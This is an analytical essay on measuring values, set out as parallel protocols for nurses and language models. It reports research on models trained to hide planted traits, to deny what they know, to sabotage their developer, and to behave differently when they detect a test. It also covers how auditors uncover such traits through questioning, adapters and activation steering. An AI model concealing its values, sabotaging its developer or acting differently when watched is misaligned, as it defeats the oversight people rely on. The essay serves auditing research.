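The auditor easily found values that show up everywhere. Using conversation alone, it identified concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but it rarely found traits that appear only with certain users, such as giving nothing but praise to researchers from Anthropic. Having the model write the user's side let the auditor find that trait nearly every time on some versions, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic and the auditor followed up on this.

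The success rates depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the trait. Averaged over all tools, the auditor found 51.3% of traits in the easiest group of models, which had learned their traits from documents and then had the milder training against confession. It found 22.2% in the hardest group, which had learned their traits from conversations and had the stronger training. In that group, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which group is more like a model that developed an unwanted value by accident, so no single figure describes how well auditing works.

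*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing on three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two benign models. It included the benign models because an auditor who reports a problem in every model would do well on a benchmark where every model has one. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. But the saboteurs were not trained to conceal what they were doing, and two benign models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. An auditor who wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

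### Training a model to describe itself

Plunkett's models got better at reporting their weights with training, and similar training also works to some extent on models that conceal their traits. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of copies of a model, each with a known planted behaviour. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that makes any of the copies describe its planted behaviour, and attached it to AuditBench models that they had not used in the training. An auditor with the adapter identified the trait 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool tested.

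They also tried the adapter on a reconstruction of Marks's model. The model reported 16 of its 52 planted behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it, but never mentioned that they all served to get high scores from reward models. If a value is what holds across many situations, the adapter helped the model report some effects of its value but not the value itself. A nurse might similarly admit to taking unwanted shifts, laughing at her manager's jokes and keeping quiet in meetings, without ever saying that she wants the manager's approval.

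Shenoy and colleagues also found that the adapter often described behaviours from its training when they attached it to models that lacked them. In one test, 33.0% of its answers about two models that deliberately underperform described deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8% of its answers about models with other hidden traits. A single answer is therefore weak evidence, but if the auditor can ask many times, the difference in rates is a useful warning.

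In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found that a closely related adapter soon memorised the models it trained on. They added variety by averaging the weights of pairs of these models, which usually produces a model that shows something of both behaviours. The averaging takes almost no compute and raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points.

### Reading and altering internal activity

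Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another. If a model acts on a value while denying it, its activations should contain some trace of that value.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested methods for uncovering secrets that models kept. One model gave advice suited to a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. The logit lens converts a model's activations partway through its computation into words, as if the model had to answer at that point. In the examples that Cywiński and colleagues show, which they chose for clarity, the logit lens produces words for "female" while the model is refusing to answer.

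Reading the models' activations helped an auditor guess their secrets, but simpler methods helped more. The best were to write the start of the model's reply for it, with words like "My secret is:", or to have it write the user's next message. In AuditBench, too, tools that read activations did worse than the best ways of questioning. These tools are still useful as a check because their errors come from a different source. Training a model not to confess targets what it says, and may not change its activations.

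However, a readable trace doesn't prove that the model uses it. A question about gender could activate the concept "female" in a model that knows nothing about the user. Comparing the model with one trained to believe that the user is a man would help to rule this out. For values, the stronger test is to alter the supposed representation and check whether the model's choices change as predicted.

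Suppose the researcher has found a pattern of activations that seems to encode the weight Macbeth gives to ceiling height. When two flats differ only in that respect, the model picks the higher ceiling 70% of the time, which implies a utility difference of ln(70/30), or 0.85. If she halves the pattern's strength, the difference should fall to about 0.42, and the model should pick the higher ceiling about 60% of the time. Choices between flats that differ only in floor area should stay the same, and altering an unrelated pattern by the same amount should not have this effect. If the model still picks the higher ceiling 70% of the time, the pattern may describe ceilings without influencing the decision.

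AuditBench shows what can go wrong when a pattern is mislabelled. The "honest" adjustment in the table came from comparing activations for honest and dishonest answers. It should have made models reveal their hidden traits, but they often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on false leads. The researchers had amplified something closer to a readiness to confess than to honesty. They could tell only because they already knew each model's hidden traits.

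One advantage of studying models is that experimenters can run causal tests of this kind. A scan can show that a region of the nurse's brain is active when she chooses her shifts, but experimenters can't halve her concern for her patients and see how her choices change.

### Planted values and ordinary ones

A method that can't recover values the experimenters planted deserves little trust elsewhere. Success is harder to interpret, because planted values may be easier to find than other values. Someone bidding for a token worth £6 only has to understand the rules, while someone bidding for a cleaner river also has to work out what the river is worth to them. Many people could bid correctly for the token and still make up an answer for the river.

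Researchers mostly plant simple traits in models, using a short final stage of training. Julian Minder and colleagues (2025) found that such narrow training leaves easily readable traces in a model's activations. Cywiński and colleagues mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation to reduce these traces. Narrow training may also make some questioning tools work better. When a model invents users from Anthropic, it is probably reproducing the conversations it trained on. A value formed gradually from all of a model's training would not come from such a distinct set of examples.

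Shenoy and colleagues have direct evidence that an adapter's success in getting a model to describe a trait depends on when the trait was planted. They planted each of two AuditBench traits in two ways. When the traits were late additions, the model with the adapter described them in 22% and 26% of answers. When the traits had been there from the start, including throughout the adapter's training, it described them in 8% and 10%. Without an adapter, the rate was 0%. The difference between early and late traits suggests that audits of late additions overstate how well the same tools would find older values.

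Plunkett's results are less discouraging. Before GPT-4o had practiced reporting its weights, it described the unplanted ones almost as accurately as the planted ones (0.46 against 0.54). But common sense could have helped it guess the unplanted weights, since its ideas about what Jean Valjean wants come from the same general knowledge it would use to guess them.

An experimenter could make planted values more realistic by planting several that conflict, spreading the evidence for them through the model's training, and letting them develop before the audit. This would cost far more than a short final stage of training. The audit would also be harder to score, because the experimenter would be less sure which values she had installed.

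### Subjects that know they are being tested

People in experiments often guess what the researcher hopes to find and act accordingly, which psychologists call demand effects. Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth (2018) measured how large these effects can be by deliberately causing them. In 11 standard tasks, they told some subjects that the researchers expected a high response and others that they expected a low one. The two groups differed by only about 0.13 standard deviations on average. This suggests that demand effects are small in games about money, but a nurse asked whether she has favourite patients may try harder to please the researcher.

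The equivalent in models is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

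Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) gives some reason to think it does. In about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor, the model said that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal representations connected with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. The suppression might also have damaged the model in other ways, so such experiments need a comparison with equally strong but unrelated changes.

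Demand effects and evaluation awareness also differ in ways that affect measurement. The nurse wants to make a good impression on a researcher she will probably never see again. A model may have been rewarded during training for behaving well in many similar tests, so its good behaviour could be specific to tests. The researcher also can't assume that the model will try to please her, because it might give whatever answer its training favoured in such situations, which could be a refusal to state any preference.

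De Quidt and colleagues' method would need little change to work on models. Suppose a model picks a creative task over a tedious one 60% of the time. The experimenter tells one set of copies that she expects them to prefer creative work, and another set that she expects them to prefer tedious work. The first set picks the creative task 66% of the time and the second 55%. If an unstated expectation has less influence than a stated one, the share without any demand effect lies between 55% and 66%, and the preference for creative tasks is real. If the shares were 90% and 20%, the original 60% would be very weak evidence of what the model prefers. The 20-model study of tasks could have used this method to check whether its models were responding to what they thought the researchers wanted.

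This check fails if the model hides a value whenever it detects a test, regardless of what the experimenter says she expects. Researchers can return to calibration to study this problem, this time also training the model to hide what they planted. Tim Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add type hints (notes about the kind of data a program handles) to its code when it believed it was being evaluated, but not in real use. They then adjusted its activations with a pattern taken from the model before this training. The adjusted model wrote code as it would in real use, even when the prompt made clear that it was being tested. Type hints are harmless, and Hua and colleagues already knew how the model behaved in real use. An auditor could make the same adjustment to a model whose behaviour in real use is unknown, but would have no known behaviour to compare the result with.

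## What a full set of experiments would require

Calibration can show that a method recovers known values. To support a claim about an unknown value, the method's results must also be repeatable, agree with those of other methods, predict choices that have consequences, and still hold after the subject reflects on them. No experiment so far has tested all of this on the same subjects. Researchers could do so by combining the existing designs into five stages and putting people and language models through them in parallel.

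Suppose researchers want to test two claims at a hospital. One is that a nurse values an extra hour with her patients at about £25. The other is that the language model the hospital uses for correspondence prefers work that helps patients to administrative work of the same length.

| Stage | Nurses | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Bid for tokens with a known cash value | An analyst looks for planted preferences in a mixture of trained and untouched copies |
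| Choices | Choose between shifts that they then work | Choose between tasks that they then do |
| Statements | Describe a shift they are proud of or one they regret, and work out a rule | Answer questions in several formats, with a neutral answer allowed |
| Reflection | Read arguments in a random order, reply to them and wait a month | Separate copies read the same arguments in different orders |
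| Prediction | Weeks later, choose between new kinds of shift | Choose between new kinds of task, in settings that resemble ordinary use |

### What would count against each claim

**Calibration.** The nurse bids £5.90 for a token worth £6, so she has understood the auction. Cason and Plott found, in an experiment with cards worth $2, that many people don't at first. If she had bid £3, she would have needed to practise before the researchers could interpret her later bids.

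With the model, false alarms matter as much as successes. Suppose the analyst detects a planted preference in 90% of the copies that have it, but also reports it in 20% of the copies that don't. If only 10 of the next 100 preferences she investigates are real, she will report 9 real ones and 18 false ones, so two-thirds of her findings will be wrong. The researchers should then improve the method before going on.

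**Choices.** The hospital offers her shifts in which pay, hours with patients, finishing time and manager vary independently, as in a discrete-choice experiment. From 60 of her choices, the researchers estimate that an hour with patients adds 0.5 to the utility of a shift and a pound adds 0.02, so an hour with patients is worth £25 to her. If she had only been avoiding her manager, the estimate for patients would be close to zero and the claim would fail. It would also fail if the estimate depended on which shift the rota assigned by default.

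Sixty choices don't measure one person's rate very precisely. If the shifts in each pair differ by two hours of time with patients, her rate could plausibly be anywhere from £11 to £39, even if the researchers knew the effect of pay exactly.

The claim about the model fails if the model mostly picks whichever task comes first, or if it chooses letters to patients only when the request for them is better written.

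**Statements.** An interviewer who hasn't seen the nurse's choices helps her arrive at a rule: "Stay with patients who have nobody else." The claim is weakened if the interviewer's first question determines the rule, or if a random colleague's rule fits the nurse's earlier choices as well as her own does. The researchers could add Schwartz's portraits, but scores on them are usually only weakly or moderately related to behaviour. The researchers need to offer the model the neutral answer because GPT-4o's preferences between countries disappeared when it could say it had none.

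**Reflection.** The nurse reads about lonely patients and exhausted staff, and a month later decides she wants to work at most two late shifts a week. The researchers can't call this limit a considered value if nurses who read the same arguments in the opposite order settle on a different one, or if a skilled persuader can move nurses equally far in either direction. The model fails this stage if its copies endorse whatever description of their values the researchers show them.

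**Prediction.** The researchers now have two predictions about a week in which the nurse has already worked two late shifts and the hospital offers her a third. The third shift pays the same as the alternative and includes four more hours with patients, but she would miss bedtime, which lowers its utility by 1.2. Based on her earlier choices, the shift's utility is higher than the alternative's by 4 × 0.5 − 1.2 = 0.8, so she should accept it about 69% of the time. Her considered view implies that she will refuse.

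The researchers write down both predictions before making the offers. If she usually refuses, her reflection changed what she does. If she keeps accepting, she resembles the smokers who want to quit, and the researchers should report her choices and her considered view as separate results. If neither prediction is more accurate than a guess based on the average nurse, the researchers have not measured anything specific to her.

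A claim about the model should specify whether it covers choices or effort, because the utilities that Zhou and Ackerman fitted predicted only choices.

### Asking fewer questions

The nurse's shifts have only a few attributes. Ranking many unrelated outcomes is harder, because 200 outcomes form 200 × 199/2 = 19,900 pairs. At ten seconds per pair, comparing them all would take a person about 55 hours.

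Most of these comparisons are unnecessary if her answers are consistent. If she prefers A to B and B to C, the researcher can infer that she prefers A to C. Merge sort, a standard algorithm, uses this inference. It sorts small groups, then combines them in pairs by comparing only the best remaining item in each. It would rank 200 outcomes in about 1,280 comparisons, or three and a half hours. No method that relies only on pairwise answers can guarantee a full ranking in fewer than 1,246, because each answer can at best halve the number of possible rankings.

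But people contradict themselves, and a wrong answer early in a sort can misplace many items. In *Just Sort It!*, Maystre and Grossglauser (2015) recommend sorting the items repeatedly until the planned number of comparisons is reached, then fitting utilities to all the answers with the Boltzmann formula. They tested this on 6,120 animated images, with answers simulated from people's real comparisons. Merge sort needed about half as many comparisons as random pairing to reach a given accuracy, which is a useful reduction but far smaller than a consistent subject would allow.

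Mazeika and colleagues used another adaptive method for language models. They began with random pairs of outcomes and fitted utilities to the answers. They then repeatedly asked about pairs of outcomes that had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few comparisons. For one dataset of 373 outcomes, they asked about 12,746 pairs, or 18% of those possible. They asked the model most questions ten times, which few people would tolerate.

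Near-ties take many repetitions to resolve under any method. If two outcomes differ by 0.1 units of utility, the nurse will pick the better one 52.5% of the time. Finding out which one is better would take about 3,100 repetitions, so it makes more sense to record a tie.

Researchers can reduce the number of comparisons much further by assuming that a few known features determine the ranking. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) proves that when n outcomes are points in a space with d dimensions, the minimum number of comparisons is on the order of 2d × log₂ n. For three dimensions and 200 outcomes, this is about 46, although some arrangements need at least 199. But if the nurse cares about something that isn't among the features, the researchers will quickly and confidently arrive at a ranking that leaves it out.

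They could also settle for a coarser answer. Wang and colleagues used 200 questions in their study of 20 models, but compared only 900 pairs because they mainly wanted to rank ten categories. Alternatively, 100 nurses could share the 19,900 pairs and finish in about 33 minutes each, but the result would describe the group rather than any one nurse.

### How many subjects

The numbers below use the usual 5% significance threshold. For experiments looking for an effect, the numbers also give an 80% chance of detecting it if it exists (80% power).

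| What the researchers want to know | What they need |
|---|---|
| The share of nurses who put patients first, to within 3 points | About 1,070 nurses (1.96² × 0.25/0.03²) |
| Whether nurses' rules and later choices correlate, if the true correlation is 0.2 | About 194 nurses |
| Whether the interviewer's first question changes a share from 80% to 70% | About 290 nurses in each group |
| Whether the order of arguments makes less than 5 points of difference | About 770 nurses in each group |
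| Whether a model's entries win 51.2% of the time and not 50% | About 13,600 independent comparisons |

The last row uses the win rate that Zhou and Ackerman found when a preferred outcome was at stake. Even if all 8,400 of their judged pairs were independent and none were ties, their experiment would have had about a 59% chance of detecting a true rate of 51.2%. Their result therefore doesn't exclude a tiny effect, but few people would fund a larger experiment to find one.

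If the nurse's value is real and each of the five stages has an independent 80% chance of confirming it, all five will confirm it only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Keeping the overall chance at 80% requires a power of about 96% at each stage, which raises the number of nurses needed from the 194 in the table to about 330.

The researchers must also recruit extra people to allow for dropouts. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 1,107 people began a study with five daily sessions and 999 finished. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), 342 people entered but only 159 completed a later follow-up, despite a prize draw. To finish with three groups of 770 for the reflection stage, the researchers would need to start with about 2,560 nurses at the lower dropout rate or 4,970 at the higher one. Losing so many people could also bias the results, since nurses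 who work the most overtime may be the least able to return.

### What it would cost

Wang and colleagues spent about $800 on model calls. Park and colleagues paid each participant in their study of digital twins $60 for the interview and a first round of surveys and experiments. For the 1,052 people in their final sample, that comes to about $63,000, or nearly 80 times as much.

Human experiments can be cheaper if they are short. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) had 300 people make paid choices online for about 13 minutes each. They earned $4.15 on average, or $1,245 in total. The full protocol would take much longer. Paying 2,310 nurses for six hours each at $20 an hour, a typical rate in these online studies, would cost about $277,000. This excludes staff, replacements for nurses who drop out and any extra pay for the shifts, and nurses would probably expect more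 than $20 an hour.

The costs per subject are closer. The $800 covered 20 models at $40 each, not much less than Park's $60 per person. Each model also provided far more data, at least 2,520 choices in the three main experiments. But with only 20 models, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between, say, capability and a preference only if the correlation is about 0.6 or higher. Asking each model more questions won't change this much, and there may not be 194 models that differ enough to count as separate subjects, since many learned from the same text.

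### Ethics and sampling

The hospital would benefit from knowing how little it could pay the nurse for a late shift, and a manager who learned that she can't say no could take advantage of her. Someone independent of the hospital should therefore hold the data, and nurses must be able to refuse to take part without their employer finding out. Park and colleagues obtained approval from their university's review board, told participants that the interviewer was an AI and did not release the interviews. Participants consented only to academic use of their data.

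Patients haven't agreed to take part, and they could come to harm if nobody chooses an unpopular shift on their ward, so the researchers can only offer shifts that the hospital can fill another way. This rules out the choices with the highest stakes, from which they might learn the most about the nurse's values. The reflection stage may also permanently change the nurse's moral views. Researchers can explain afterwards how they chose the arguments, but they can't restore her earlier views. With models, the main danger is that a copy trained to hold and conceal a harmful value ends up in use, so the researchers have to keep it contained.

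A large sample can still miss the people whose values are least well known. Park and colleagues set quotas for age, education and other characteristics, but only 2.3% of their participants (about 24 people) had not finished high school, compared with a target of 10.6%. Counting each of them 4.6 times would bring the group up to its target share, but the result for the group would still be uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* accepted only people who had completed at least ten earlier studies, who may answer differently from newcomers.

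It is less clear what a representative sample of models would be. Researchers could weight models by how many people use them, or give every developer equal weight, and the two samples could support different conclusions about what "AI systems" prefer.

### Subjects that change or disappear

The protocol takes about five months, during which the nurse might have a child or lose a patient she was close to. With only two measurements, researchers can't distinguish a change in her values from measurement error. Three measurements can separate them across a group, if the questionnaire is equally reliable each time and later changes don't depend on earlier ones. Suppose scores correlate at 0.72 between neighbouring rounds and at 0.65 between the first and the last. Then

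reliability = 0.72 × 0.72/0.65 ≈ 0.80

and the true values correlate at 0.65/0.72, or about 0.90, from one round to the next. Both error and change are present, and error accounts for more of the shortfall. A group of nurses who have no interviews and read no arguments would show how much of the change would have happened anyway.

A model with fixed weights and no memory of earlier sessions doesn't change over time, so its "weeks later" test can take place the same afternoon, as long as the tasks are new. But the hospital may have replaced the model by the time the nurses finish. Park and colleagues collected their human data in 2024 and simulated the participants first with GPT-4o and later with Claude Opus 5.5. The two models distorted people's answers in different ways, and the researchers warn that a commercial model's behaviour can change between versions. Models with downloadable weights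 avoid this problem. For other models, the developer would have to keep the tested version available, and any successor would have to go through the stages as a new subject.

### Results that don't replicate

Many findings in psychology and neighbouring fields fail when someone repeats the experiment. *Should We Trust Social Science Research?* (Stewart-Williams) summarises a project in which Andrew Tyner and colleagues retested 274 findings from papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 55% held up, and the effects that did were roughly half their original size. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) reports similar success rates in psychology, economics, education, business, sociology and political science, so using economists' instruments instead of psychologists' won't avoid the problem.

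More of the effects may exist than the 55% suggests. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) reanalysed the project and found that one original study and one repetition are often not enough to tell whether an effect exists. Methods that combined the two gave evidence of an effect in 59% to 81% of cases.

Smaller effects require much larger studies. If researchers expect a correlation of 0.2 from the literature but the true figure is 0.1, they need about 780 people instead of 194. Relying on several published findings adds further risk. If a protocol needed five findings, each with an independent 55% chance of holding up, there would be only a 5% chance that all five did. The researchers should therefore repeat each instrument's basic result on a separate group of nurses before they start.

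Researchers should also publish the raw data and every step of the analysis. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes attempts to recalculate the results of 64 recent articles. Teams fully reproduced the results of 58% of the articles from the final dataset, but only 28% from the raw data. A researcher's expectations could easily influence undocumented steps, such as deciding whom to exclude, and so change what value the nurse appears to have.

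### What researchers could do now

Some stages need money and cooperation more than new science. A university and a willing hospital could already run the token auctions, shift choices and interviews, and make the later predictions. Researchers can already plant simple preferences in models, record the models' choices between tasks and test predictions on new tasks.

In the reflection stage, researchers can randomise the order of arguments, but they don't yet have a reliable way to tell whether good reasons or skilful persuasion changed people's minds. With models, they need ways to find values that formed gradually during training, and tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary use. They also need a way to calibrate measurements of people's moral values. An experimenter can make a token worth £6 to the nurse, but nobody knows how to give her a known degree of concern for patients,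 and there would be good ethical reasons not to try.

Some parts may be impossible, such as giving the nurse a real choice about the far future or checking what she would think after unlimited reflection. For machines, Brown and colleagues show that a short test can verify alignment exactly if the machine is rational, the relevant features are known and the tester can ask about its rewards or preferences. If the tester can only ask what the machine would do in each situation, exact verification is impossible.
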